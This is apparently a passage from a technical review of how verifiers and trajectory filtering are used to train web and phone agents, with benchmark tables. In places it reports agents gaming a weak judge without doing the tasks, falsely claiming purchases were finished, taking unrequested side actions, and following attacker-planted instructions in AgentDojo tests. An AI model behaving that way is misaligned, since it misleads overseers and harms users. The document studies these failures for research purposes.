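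The researchers tested VeriCUA on AndroidWorld, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, whose tasks use scientific desktop software. All the verifiers used Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers compared VeriCUA with the prompted judge, which saw only the instruction and the last screenshot, and with a checking script that the model wrote for each task and ran once. The table counts abstentions as rejections.

| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
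|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA, precision | 90.6% | 80.3% | 77.4% |
| VeriCUA, recall | 87.9% | 71.3% | 60.0% |
| VeriCUA, false positive rate | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| VeriCUA, share of attempts decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| Prompted judge, false positive rate | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Checking script, false positive rate | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |

VeriCUA had by far the lowest false positive rate on all three tests. The AndroidWorld result comes from few attempts, and its 7.7% represents only three wrongly accepted failures. The difference on ScienceBoard is more convincing. The checking scripts there often inspected the wrong places because the model had written them without first exploring the software.

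The OSWorld result may understate VeriCUA's precision. The researchers say that about 18 of its 28 false positives were real successes that OSWorld's official checks had wrongly failed. Correcting those labels would raise its precision to about 93%, but the researchers don't report the same correction for the other verifiers, so this figure can't be compared with those verifiers' scores.

### What abstention and new evidence add

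When a verifier is used only as a filter, abstaining has the same effect as rejecting, since neither adds a training example. Recording abstentions separately is still useful, because people can review those attempts by hand, and a training method that penalises failures can leave them out to avoid punishing successes that the verifier couldn't confirm.

Abstention also skews the data towards tasks that are easy to check. VeriCUA's recall falls as the number of mandatory requirements rises, because a single unknown prevents acceptance. If the verifier had an independent 95% chance of confirming each of ten requirements, it would confirm all ten about 60% of the time. Such a filter would therefore discard many successes on the long tasks where training examples are already scarce.

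Verifiers abstain much less often when they can read stored data. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of attempts from the screen alone and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. Recall rose from 57.6% to 87.9%, and false positives stayed at three.

When VeriCUA had only recordings to work with, it had little advantage over a well-designed single prompt. With the same Gemini model, the judge from *OSReward* was correct on 87.0% of that benchmark and VeriCUA on 87.2%. On the hard subset, VeriCUA scored 70.4% and the *OSReward* judge 57.0%, but 70% of those trajectories are failures, which favors a stricter verifier. In balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, VeriCUA was only slightly ahead on the hard subset (68.3% to 65.2%) and was behind on the whole benchmark (86.3% to 88.2%). This suggests that most of VeriCUA's advantage comes from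 the new evidence rather than from longer deliberation.

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by giving the same model the same trajectories with and without tools. Their 516 trajectories cover web research, file and database work, and office documents. For the office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to rebuild the computer's final state, and they corrected OSWorld's labels by hand because its scripts miss some details. Tools raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

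Access to the environment helps, but verifiers with these scores still make many errors. A better model can make up for some of the missing access, as Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without any tools. More interaction with the environment also improved the verdicts, but more reasoning did not reliably do so.

Inspecting the device takes time and computing power. On its first set of AndroidWorld tasks, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) and 97 seconds per attempt, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the checking script. Checking 10,000 attempts at that speed would take eleven days on one device, or about five hours on 50. Recordings take more tokens, up to 378,000 each, because the verifier examines them along several separate paths.

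Sun, Yu and colleagues proposed VeriCUA for selecting training data but did not train an agent with it. In the programming experiments, the gain was proportional to precision, so a filter with half as many false positives should produce a better agent. But VeriCUA also changes which tasks enter the data, and only a training run would show how much that matters.

### Rebuilding the website

If researchers control the website, a program can compute the right answer in advance. WebArena works this way, but experts had to write its checks, and it covers only a handful of sites. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, automated the process with GPT-5.2 as a coding agent. From screenshots of a real website, the agent wrote a working copy with its own database, then tested it in a browser and fixed the bugs it found. On average, a copy took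 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60.

The coding agent also wrote an interface that lets programs query the site's data, but the web agent in training can't use it. A model then wrote about 50 tasks for each site, each with a program to find the correct result. On a copy of an apartment-rental site, one task was to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price and report the name and price of the first. The program ran the same search through the interface and stored the result, and the web agent's answer was checked for that result.

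For the cereal errand, a program could query the database for the cheapest cereal and then look for a new order containing it. That check would reject both failed attempts. A check that only searched the final answer for "oat flakes" would accept the attempt that stopped at the cart.

Some of the published checks have this weakness. One task, on a copy of an electronics store, is to sign in, save two products and report how many items are saved. The check requires only the answer "2", which the agent could give without saving anything. Another task is to report the number of search results, and its check requires only that the answer contain "2", so "12" would apparently also pass.

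Inspecting the data after the attempt would avoid the first problem. Awadallah and colleagues compare the whole database before and after an attempt on their own imitation sites, which would also reveal an extra box in the order. But the interface that Chae and colleagues use leaves out payments, so fully checking the cereal errand would take more work.

Four graduate students with computer science backgrounds reviewed a sample of 30 tasks. They found that an agent could carry out 90% of the tasks as written, but only 76% of the checks judged completion correctly. The most common fault was that a site filled its database with different random data after a reset, so the stored answers no longer matched. Such a check mostly rejects correct attempts, which does little harm to a filter, and rerunning the programs fixes it. An answer that the agent can guess is worse because it lets failed attempts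 through. Since a programmed check always gives the same verdict, a faulty one can repeat its error every time. The paper doesn't report how many errors of each kind there were.

### Agents trained on the copies

Chae and colleagues used rejection-sampling fine-tuning to train two small models on 97 copied sites, using the programmed checks as the filter. They left out any website that also appears in the tests.

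| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks | Qwen3-4B | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks | Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | Qwen3-4B | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web, 220 tasks | Llama-3.2-3B | 11.4% | 24.5% |

The gains range from 10 to 29 tasks, all on sites the agents had not practised on. A version of WebJudge graded the Online-Mind2Web attempts, so those scores are less certain than the WebArena-Lite scores. Training the same models on a large collection of existing agent data gave a similar result in one of the four cases (24.1% for Llama on Online-Mind2Web). The results in the other three were clearly lower.

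One objection to training on copies is that they are narrower than the live web. Xue and colleagues raise the same objection to test environments in general, because modern websites are very hard to replicate in full. Of the 136 sites that Chae and colleagues tried to copy, 39 did not yield a usable version, and sites built around video or documents were especially difficult. When reviewers tested search, it worked only 81% of the time. Copies made from screenshots also lack much of what makes live sites hard to browse. The difficulties listed by He and colleagues include floating ads, pop-up windows and constant updates, and an agent trained only on copies may never have had to close a pop-up.

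The Online-Mind2Web results partly answer this objection, because the agents improved on tasks that run on real websites. Results also generally rose with the number of copied sites, which suggests that variety can make up for some lack of realism. But the best score was only 24.5%, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same models would have learned more from live sites.

These results show that an agent can learn from attempts checked by programs, but not that these checks improve it more than a model judge would. The closest comparison is with PAE, an earlier method in which one model invents tasks for the original sites and another judges the attempts. Chae and colleagues trained agents with both methods for three kinds of site, and the agents trained with their own method improved more. But the methods also use different websites and tasks, and clearer tasks could explain part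 of the difference.

Researchers could use the copies for a cleaner test. They would collect one set of attempts, filter it once with the programs and once with a prompted judge, keep the same number of trajectories from each, and train an agent on each filtered set. Chae and colleagues did not run this experiment. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence that the verifier matters for web agents. They changed only the judge between reinforcement-learning runs, and the agent trained with the weakest judge learned to satisfy it without doing the tasks.

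## Which parts of a trajectory are worth copying

A verifier gives one verdict on a whole attempt, but fine-tuning copies every step of the attempts it accepts. These two attempts at the cereal errand both take eight steps:

| Step | Attempt that succeeds | Attempt that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the cereal category | Opens the cereal category |
| 2 | Clicks an advertisement for bowls | Sorts by price |
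| 3 | Goes back to the cereals | Opens the oat flakes |
| 4 | Sorts by price per kilo instead of price | Checks that they are in stock |
| 5 | Opens the top result, the oat flakes | Puts them in the cart |
| 6 | Puts them in the cart | Opens the cart |
| 7 | Places the order | Goes to the checkout |
| 8 | Reports the purchase | Reports a purchase without placing the order |

The successful attempt sorted the list the wrong way and succeeded only because the oat flakes also happen to be the cheapest cereal by weight. Filtering by outcome keeps all eight of its steps for training, including the wrong sort and the pointless click, and discards the failed attempt, in which seven steps were good. The filter therefore keeps six of the 13 good steps in the table.

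Lucky mistakes do less harm when the agent makes many attempts. If the verifier is always right, the share of accepted trajectories that take action $a$ after the history $h$ is

$$q(a \mid g, h) = \pi_{\theta_0}(a \mid g, h)\cdot\frac{P(\text{success} \mid g, h, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid g, h)}$$

An action becomes more common among the accepted trajectories if it leads to success more often than the agent's average action at that point, and less common if it does so less often. Suppose the agent sorts by price 60% of the time and succeeds in 80% of those attempts. The other 40% of the time, it wrongly sorts by price per kilo and succeeds in 20%. Trajectories with the wrong sort then make up 14% of those accepted, down from 40% of all attempts.

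A click on an advertisement that wastes two steps but doesn't change the chance of success is as common after filtering as before, no matter how many attempts the agent makes. Filtering on outcome can therefore weaken habits that make success less likely, but not habits that only waste steps. Even the harmful habits fade reliably only if the training set contains many trajectories that pass through similar situations. If the designer keeps one success per task, chance plays a large part in which habits enter the training set. If the agent never completes a task, filtering discards all of its good steps on that task.

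### Masking the harmful steps

One remedy is to judge each step separately and leave the bad ones out of the loss, as Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, do for agents that repair software. They give every step a weight $w_t$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D} \sum_{t} w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid g, h_t)$$

The weight is 0 if a model acting as critic marks the step as harmful, and 1 otherwise. A masked step stays in the history $h_t$ that the agent reads at later steps, so the agent can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. For example, if the critic masked the click on the advertisement, the agent would still learn to go back from the wrong page, but it wouldn't learn to click the advertisement.

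The critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, first works out what the shortest correct solution would be. It then labels each step as good, unnecessary or harmful, without information on whether the attempt succeeded. Labelling 5,000 trajectories cost $660, or about 13 cents each.

The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's attempts to fix software bugs, using 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures. They tested each version seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs:

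| Training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Successes only | 30.9% |
| Successes and failures | 28.5% |
| Successes, and failures with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Successes and failures, both with harmful steps masked | 29.4% |

Adding the failures unmasked lowered the score, but masking their harmful steps raised it to 1.3 points above ordinary filtering (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). However, retraining the same model with a different random seed changes its score by 1.1 points on average, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs for this comparison. It does report them for models trained only on failures, where masking raised the average score from 28.5% to 29.7%. The benefit of masking is probably real but small.

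Here too, the student learned a good deal from a stronger teacher's failed attempts. Training on them alone raised its score from 7.0% to 28.5%, nearly as much as training on successes did.

### What the critic's mistakes cost

Slinko and colleagues checked the critic against 444 hand-labelled steps. It found only 28% of the harmful steps, and only 60% of the steps it marked as harmful were harmful. In the failed trajectories, it marked 7.1% of steps. If the same error rates apply there, about 15% of the steps were harmful, and masking reduced their share of the remaining training data only to about 12%.

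Surprisingly, even such a weak critic helped. It may catch the most damaging mistakes, or part of the measured gain may be luck.

Masking steps in the successful attempts as well lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, probably in part because the critic marked good steps as mistakes. Successful attempts contain fewer mistakes, so a larger share of the steps marked in them are probably fine. The critic also compares every step with the shortest solution it can find, so it may mark a step that looks like a detour but gave the agent information it needed. On the cereal errand, it might mark a step where the agent reads the second page of the list instead of sorting it. The researchers do not test these explanations.

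A judgment of whether the whole trajectory succeeded can serve as a check on the critic. If it succeeded, none of its steps prevented success, so removing any of them helps less. A critic with this many false alarms is most useful on trajectories that the filter would otherwise discard.

### Keeping the beginning of a failed attempt

A simpler method is to cut a failed trajectory at its first mistake and keep what came before. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes using this method to train phone agents at Alibaba. A judge reads the task, the actions and the screenshots, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. It gives more weight to the screenshots than to the agent's claims. If the attempt failed, the judge finds the longest run of correct actions from the start. For the failed attempt in the table, this method would keep the first seven steps and drop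 the false report.

The attempt that bought the wrong box would be cut where the agent should have sorted the list, which would remove every later step, including the competent checkout. The checkout is hard to keep even with masking, because paying is the wrong action when the wrong box is in the cart.

Cutting is more sensitive than masking to a judge's false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to 5% of good steps, and an attempt begins with 30 good steps. On average, masking would remove one or two of them, while cutting at the first objection would remove about 15.

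Each kept beginning stops before the first mistake, so the kept data also contain no recoveries and few endings. An agent trained mostly on them would get plenty of practice at opening apps and searching, but little at checking out or reporting a result. MAI-UI's training data also include complete trajectories from people and other agents, which should limit this problem.

The 8-billion-parameter MAI-UI model completes 70.7% of AndroidWorld's tasks, compared with 47.6% for the general model it started from. But Zhou and colleagues also added human demonstrations, grounding training and online reinforcement learning, and they don't report how much reusing failed attempts contributed. For reinforcement learning, they grade attempts with programmed checks and a model judge, and they report that the combination agrees with people 83% of the time. That figure covers whole attempts, so it doesn't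 measure how accurately the judge locates the first mistake.

### Partial credit for the requirements met

LG AI Research measures progress by counting how many of the task's requirements the agent has met. In *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation*, a model turns the task into a list of $n$ constraints, each with a required value $v_i$. "Find a hotel in Paris for 2–3 August" becomes a location, a start date and an end date. At any page $o$, the score is

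$$\text{CSR}_g(o) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(c_i \mid o, g) = v_i\big]$$

where CSR stands for constraint satisfaction rate and $f$ is a judge that reads the current value of constraint $c_i$ from the page. The pipeline computes this after every step and keeps the shortest beginning of the trajectory that reaches the highest score. In one example, the agent's third action lowered the score, so only the first two remain.

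If the agent stopped too early, the kept part may end with the agent falsely claiming to be finished. The pipeline then makes the claim true by rewriting the task to fit what the agent did, as *NNetNav* does. For example, one agent was asked for a New Orleans hotel for three people on 8 February but got only the place and date right, so the new task is to search for hotels there on that date. A model also rewrites the agent's reasoning for stopping. On the cereal errand, the attempt that stopped at the cart could become an example of "put the cheapest cereal in the cart".

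Keeping the usable beginnings of trajectories recovered a lot of data. Of 150,000 trajectories by Llama models, only about 16,000 met every constraint, but about 65,000 had a usable beginning. To reduce errors, the pipeline keeps only the examples on which two different judge models agree.

The researchers trained a 24-billion-parameter model and tested it on 120 booking tasks across 20 live websites:

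| Training data | Tasks completed | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 25.0% | 55.0% |
| All trajectories | 29.4% | 57.2% |
| Partial successes | 29.9% | 60.2% |

Training on partial successes led to about six more finished tasks than training on successes alone. The gain over training on all trajectories was less than one task, so the experiment provides little evidence that selecting trajectories helps agents finish more tasks. The paper also describes a run that trained on all trajectories and then on successes, and it is unclear whether the middle row refers to that run. The gain in constraints met is larger, but it is measured with the same kind of score used to select the training data, although GPT-4o did the scoring in the test.

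Counting the constraints an agent meets works best when the page displays them, as a booking form displays dates and places. An order confirmation doesn't show whether the item was the cheapest of forty. The score also gives all constraints equal weight, although some are much easier to meet than others. The trained agent got the location right in 79% of cases and the number of guests in 25%. Easy constraints usually come early in a booking, so partial successes contain many examples of constraints the agent already handles well and fewer of those it often gets wrong.

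### Fara-1.5: three verifiers for one trajectory

The pipeline behind Fara-1.5 discards a trajectory if it was inefficient or if the agent should have consulted the user and didn't, even if the agent completed the task. Awadallah and colleagues first have a model write tasks for live websites and for six imitation sites, which cover email, a calendar, media streaming, machine-learning experiments, marketplaces and scheduling. Some of the tasks for live sites are deliberately ambiguous or impossible.

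GPT-5.4, the teacher, then attempts the tasks. It completes 83% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks, compared with 67% for the team of agents that produced the earlier model's data, so fewer attempts are wasted. The researchers forbid it to build complex URLs that jump straight to a results page. These shortcuts are efficient but make poor training examples, because smaller models struggle to reproduce them and need to practise the clicks that the shortcuts skip.

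Another model plays the user, answering the teacher's questions and sometimes adding a follow-up request once the task is done. On live sites, a separate check ends the attempt and discards it if the teacher asks about something with real consequences, such as logging in or paying.

Three verifiers judge each finished trajectory, and all of them must accept it:

| Verifier | What it checks | Requirement |
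|---|---|---|
| Correctness, live sites | The Universal Verifier's process score, between 0 and 1 | At least 0.8 |
| Correctness, imitation sites | The change in the database, or the final answer | Matches the task |
| Efficiency | Loops and unnecessary actions, rated from 1 to 5 | At least 4 |
| Consulting the user | Questions asked before irreversible steps and when information is missing | Follows the rule for that kind of task |

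For the last of these, a model checks whether the user authorised the irreversible step, specified the task fully and provided the necessary personal details. The eight possible combinations of results determine what the agent should do. If the user writes "You have my permission to submit the purchase", the agent should collect any missing details and submit. A request to book a standard room for certain dates doesn't count as permission, so the agent should fill in the form and ask before submitting it.

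By that standard, "buy the cheapest cereal" probably doesn't authorise payment either. The successful attempt in the table would fail this check because the agent placed the order without asking, and it might also lose the efficiency rating because of its detour. The rule is a sensible default for an agent that learns by imitation. A user may find it tedious to confirm a purchase they have just requested, but confirming takes a few seconds and can save them from paying for an unwanted order.

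The filter also accepts some failures, because on live sites the process score doesn't require the task to be finished. On WebTailBench, the team's own test of less common web tasks, the teacher met the 0.8 process threshold on 79.6% of tasks but reached a correct final state on only 57.4%. At least a quarter of the attempts that met the threshold therefore ended in the wrong state. This share may be lower in the training data if the training tasks are easier. Some of the accepted failures are worth keeping, such as an honest report that a product is out of stock, but others may contain mistakes.

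### Results, and what the verifiers contributed

The students come fairly close to their teacher on everyday tasks but not on harder ones:

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench, final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B, the earlier model | 73.5% | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| Fara-1.5, 4 billion parameters | 80.8% | 57.3% | 27.4% |
| Fara-1.5, 9 billion | 86.6% | 63.4% | 32.3% |
| Fara-1.5, 27 billion | 89.3% | 72.3% | 40.2% |
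| GPT-5.4, the teacher | 93.4% | 83.4% | 57.4% |

On new tasks from the six imitation sites, the 9-billion-parameter model averages 71.8% and the teacher averages 79.4%. Fara-7B, which was not trained on such sites, averages 18.8%.

Awadallah and colleagues report no experiment that removes one of the three verifiers, so we don't know how much each contributes. We can't work this out from the comparison with Fara-7B either, because too much else changed.

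The reasons for using the efficiency verifier are mostly practical, since pointless clicks waste users' time and add to computing costs. But the verifier could make agents less robust, because it penalizes unnecessary actions, and any attempt in which the agent takes a wrong turn and corrects itself contains some. A threshold of 4 out of 5 allows small slips, but it may exclude the long recoveries that are hardest to learn. Masking the wasted steps would preserve those recoveries, if a judge could identify the steps reliably.

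The paper gives slightly more evidence about consulting the user. Unlike Fara-7B, the new models learn to complete an irreversible step once the user agrees. They still stop at such points about as often as Fara-7B did, though the paper doesn't publish the rates. Learning to finish a purchase with permission therefore doesn't seem to have made them more likely to act without it.

### Side effects in successful attempts

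An agent can buy the requested oat flakes but also sign the user up for a newsletter. Judges are very poor at noticing such side effects from a recording. Lù and colleagues asked their annotators and nine of their judges whether each agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. The judges' precision ranged from 6.6% to 14.1%.

Based on the reported figures, annotators found such actions in 72 of 1,106 trajectories, or 6.5%. The worst of the nine judges had about the same precision as one that flagged trajectories at random. GPT-4o, reading the accessibility tree, caught 92% of the cases but flagged more than three quarters of all trajectories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the last screenshot, did best. Dropping everything it flagged would reduce the share of trajectories with side effects from 6.5% to about 4.6%, but would also remove a fifth of the data.

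These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The question about side effects is also vague, since many harmless clicks could in theory have them. The same judges were much better at detecting loops. Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected them with 83% precision and 95% recall when it read the accessibility tree, although loops were also far more common and appeared in about half of the trajectories. This suggests that a model can judge efficiency more reliably than side effects.

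Researchers who control the website don't have to rely on a recording. The database comparison on Fara-1.5's imitation sites would reveal a newsletter subscription even if no screenshot showed it.

### Rule-breaking in successful attempts

Comparing the database before and after a task won't reveal that the agent skipped a required step, such as asking for confirmation. It may also miss violations if the success check looks at only part of the data. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) measured how often successful agents break explicit rules. The agents worked in AgentDojo, a test environment for banking, travel and office tasks in which some of the data they read contains instructions planted by an attacker. Yu wrote a one-page policy for each area, with rules such as sending money only to recipients the account holder has named or already dealt with. A program checked every action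 against the policy.

Of 570 successful training trajectories, 71 contained an action that the checker would have refused. In 26 of these, the action was exactly what the user had asked for, so the checker was wrong. The other 45, about 8% of the successes, broke a rule. Yu recommends an easy test before training, which is to run the checker on the untrained agent's successful attempts and look for refusals of actions that users requested.

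Yu then trained an 8-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on new tasks, again with planted instructions:

| Training | Attempts that broke a rule | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Successes | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Successes that broke no rule | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| The same, then preference training against violations | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

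Adding the rules to the filter made little difference to how often the agent broke them. Yu explains that most successes already followed the rules, so the stricter filter removed few trajectories. Yet the model trained only on successes with no recorded violations still broke a rule in more than a quarter of the test attempts. Leaving out examples of rule-breaking doesn't teach an agent to avoid it, probably because the accepted trajectories come from tasks the agent could already do properly. They give it little guidance in the situations where it tends to break the rules.

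Preference training worked much better because its negative examples were trajectories that broke a rule, cut off right after the forbidden action. When the negative examples were failures that broke no rule, 31.9% of attempts still contained a violation.

Some of the improvement came from avoidance, though. The trained model used certain tools less even when the rules allowed them. Permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts, and in one training run the model stopped completing the travel tasks that required a calendar entry. A shopping agent that learned the same avoidance might stop placing orders altogether. To learn when an action is allowed, an agent needs examples of that action both where the rules allow it and where they forbid it, but even with such examples, the model still failed on the calendar entries.

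These agents call named tools, which makes their actions easy to check. A request to send money includes the recipient and the amount, but a web agent's click specifies only a screen position or an element number. To apply the same rules to a click, a checker would first have to work out from the page what the click would do, and mistakes in that step would add to those of the rules.

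## Repeated rounds, and comparison with reinforcement learning

If an agent orders the right cereal in one attempt out of five, fine-tuning on the successful attempts may teach it to do so nearly every time. But filtering leaves no examples to train on for a task the agent never completes. Researchers have responded by repeating the loop with each improved model, finding other ways to reach a first success, and learning from the failed attempts that filtering discards.

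### What filtering can make reliable

Two measures separate reliable success from occasional success. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent completes in a single attempt, and pass@N is the share that it completes at least once in N attempts. To estimate pass@N for one task, researchers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ that succeed, and work out how often a random selection of $N$ of them would include a success. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, use the standard formula:

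$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - \binom{n-c}{N} \Big/ \binom{n}{N}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%.

Agents with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in how much they gain from rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Suppose one agent completes each task half the time, while another always completes half of the tasks and never completes the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@4 is 94% for the first and 50% for the second. Filtering can therefore give the first agent successful examples of nearly every task, while the second gets examples only of tasks it already completes every time.

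With a perfect verifier and N attempts per task, one round of training can directly raise pass@1 to at most the old pass@N. The agent may exceed this limit because tasks share skills. For example, an agent that learns to sort cereals by price may then succeed at buying coffee, which it had never done before, and the next round can collect those successes too.

More sampling can't fix some failures. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent could not do certain spreadsheet tasks without actions such as triple-clicking or holding down Shift. Completing the set of actions raised the 32-billion-parameter agent's OSWorld score by 4.84 points, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning later added 3.13. Agents can also fail for lack of memory. To compare two products, an agent has to remember the first while it looks at the second, and *WebGym* reports that training brought only limited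 improvement until the model had to write and update a memory at every step.

### Several rounds on phones and desktops

In *UI-Voyager*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used repeated rounds to train a 4-billion-parameter phone agent. They generated tasks by changing the dates, quantities and file names in AndroidWorld's templates, and kept the attempts that passed rule-based checks of the apps' state. Each round used new tasks, and each round after the first sampled attempts from the latest model.

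The agent's pass@1 rose from 37% to 64.0% after one round and 73.2% after three. Pass@N also rose at every N the researchers measured, so the agent was solving new tasks, not just becoming more consistent on tasks it could already do. But the first round, which brought most of the gain, used trajectories from Qwen3-VL models of several sizes, so some of the new ability may have come from larger models. The training tasks were also built from the test's templates, which makes the scores weak evidence of how well the agent would handle unfamiliar apps.

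EvoCUA, a desktop agent from the Chinese company Meituan, learns from tasks that a model writes together with programs to check them. Its sampling rule spends more attempts on harder tasks. The designer chooses increasing budgets $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and decreasing thresholds $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$, and each task gets the smallest budget at which its observed success rate meets the threshold:

$$K^* = k_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \min\{\, i : \text{SR}(k_i) \ge \tau_i \,\}$$

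Suppose sampling stops after 4 attempts if at least 75% succeed, after 16 if at least 25% succeed, and otherwise after 64. Tasks with success chances of 0.9, 0.3, 0.02 and 0 would then typically take 4, 16, 64 and 64 attempts, for a total of 148 instead of the 256 used if every task gets 64. The 2% task would keep its 73% chance of producing a success. The data would also be more balanced, with about four successes from the easiest task instead of 58. But most attempts would now go to tasks where a fallible judge's precision is lowest, so the rule suits programmed checks better than prompted judges.

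A judge model then masks redundant steps in the successful attempts. Xue and colleagues report that without this strict filtering, repeated training made the agent fragile, and it learned conflicting actions for the same screen or clicked the same spot endlessly. If a task is impossible, they remove all the intermediate actions and keep only the reasoning and the final report of failure, so the agent can learn to give up correctly without learning to take needless actions first.

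They tested repeated filtering on its own with an early version of another model, OpenCUA-72B:

| Round | Training samples | Gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 2.61 points |
| 2 | 226,000 | 6.79 points |
| 3 | 1 million | 8.12 points |

The third round pooled data from all three rounds and retrained the original model. It used more than four times as much data as the second but added only 1.33 points. Because the amount of data also changed between rounds, the table can't show how much of the improvement came from sampling with a better model.

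Xue and colleagues also recommend using only fresh data from the current model, even though pooling old data worked for them. They explain that more data helps, but older trajectories fit the current model less well, and noise harms a better model more. They also found that too many examples of successful endings make an agent stop early, much as OpenWebVoyager's agent did over its three rounds.

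### Reaching the first success

When independent attempts keep failing, a designer can make the task easier. *WebGym* lists the facts a correct result must satisfy, groups them, and generates simpler tasks from some of the groups. One task asks for a piano concert by a Chopin Competition prize winner, with details of the pianist and the event. It has nine facts in three groups, from which the method makes five easier tasks, such as finding only the pianist's details. An agent can succeed at these first and then apply what it learns to the full task.

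Another approach is to tell the agent what went wrong last time. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) used GPT-5.1 as a teacher to attempt web tasks. After each attempt, a model wrote a reflection on the failure and how to recover, which the teacher received at every step of its next attempt. Sampling stopped after two successes or five rounds. Among more than 1,500 tasks that failed in the first round, 33.6% reached two successes by the fifth round, compared with 20.9% when the teacher retried without reflections.

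The researchers left the reflections out of the training data and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the successful steps. A second model learned from trajectories collected without reflection:

| Test | Success without reflection | Success with reflection | Steps without reflection | Steps with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 83.3% | 82.7% | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 60.8% | 59.4% | 19.4 | 16.0 |
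| WebTailBench | 50.1% | 55.4% | 18.5 | 14.8 |

Reflection made the agent faster but improved its success rate on only one of the three tests. One possible reason is that the student never receives the hint that made a good action obvious to the teacher. If a reflection mentions that the cheapest cereal is on the second page, the teacher can go straight there, and the student learns to copy the move without knowing the reason for it. Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

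*From Local Skills to Long-Horizon Web Tasks* (Feng, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reuses progress from failed attempts with a method called SCOPE. A model identifies the parts of each attempt that achieved something, such as reaching the order history. The next attempt replays those parts to return to a promising page, then explores from there. It also receives the model's account of what went wrong from that page before.

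This saves the most on long tasks. If a task needs ten decisions and the agent gets each right half the time, it succeeds from scratch once in about 1,000 attempts. If it could always resume after its last correct decision, about 20 tries would be enough on average. Resuming is harder on real web tasks, because a model has to recognise which decisions were correct, and replaying a purchase on a live shop would place another order.

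SCOPE trains only on complete successful trajectories, with the ordinary imitation loss. Failed attempts help to produce those trajectories but are never included in the loss. A method can therefore use failures heavily during sampling and still train by rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

### Finding the step where attempts diverge

Failures can also show which step to correct. UI-Voyager's second stage compares successful and failed attempts at the same task to find a point where both reached the same screen but took actions with different results. It then trains the agent to take the successful action at that point in the failed attempt. For example, in a task to turn off Bluetooth, one attempt swiped up from the home screen and failed, while another swiped down to the quick settings and succeeded. The correction applies only to the upward swipe.

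Starting from the 73.2% agent, this method reached 81.0%, while the reinforcement-learning algorithms GRPO and PPO levelled off at about 76%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO and PPO penalizing every step of a failed attempt equally. The method still needs at least one success on the task. It also matches screens by visual similarity, so a blinking cursor or an animation can make it miss a match, and it can match identical screens that have different histories.

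EvoCUA makes similar comparisons but trains on them with DPO. In one kind of pair, the preferred output is the correct action and the rejected output is the agent's mistake. In the other, which starts from the screen after the mistake, the preferred output is to stop and diagnose the problem rather than carry on. This second kind provides examples of recovery, which demonstrations usually lack. DPO added 3.21 points to the 32-billion-parameter agent's score and 3.02 points to the 72-billion-parameter agent's, about as much as filtering had added (3.13 and 3.69 points). But DPO was always applied after filtering, so the experiments don't show what it would have achieved on its own.

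*RMSWeb* compares successful runs with failed or inefficient ones to choose 4,500 important steps for reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and rules compare them with the action from a successful run. If none of the proposals is good enough, the agent imitates the successful action. This stage raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's score on Online-Mind2Web from 59.4% to 66.4%. The same training on the full data raised it only to 60.8%, so most of the benefit depended on choosing the right steps.

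### Filtering against reinforcement learning

An early comparison favoured reinforcement learning. On Android tasks in 2024, the DigiRL method reached 67.2%, compared with 57.8% for filtered behaviour cloning. Newer results usually point the same way, but the size of the difference varies a great deal. Feng and colleagues provide a wide set of comparisons with ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT):

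| Test | Model | Initial imitation | RFT | Reinforcement learning | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9% | 40.9% | 45.8% (WebRL) | 54.3% |
| WebArena-Lite | Qwen2.5 3B | 20.2% | 36.5% | – | 40.2% |
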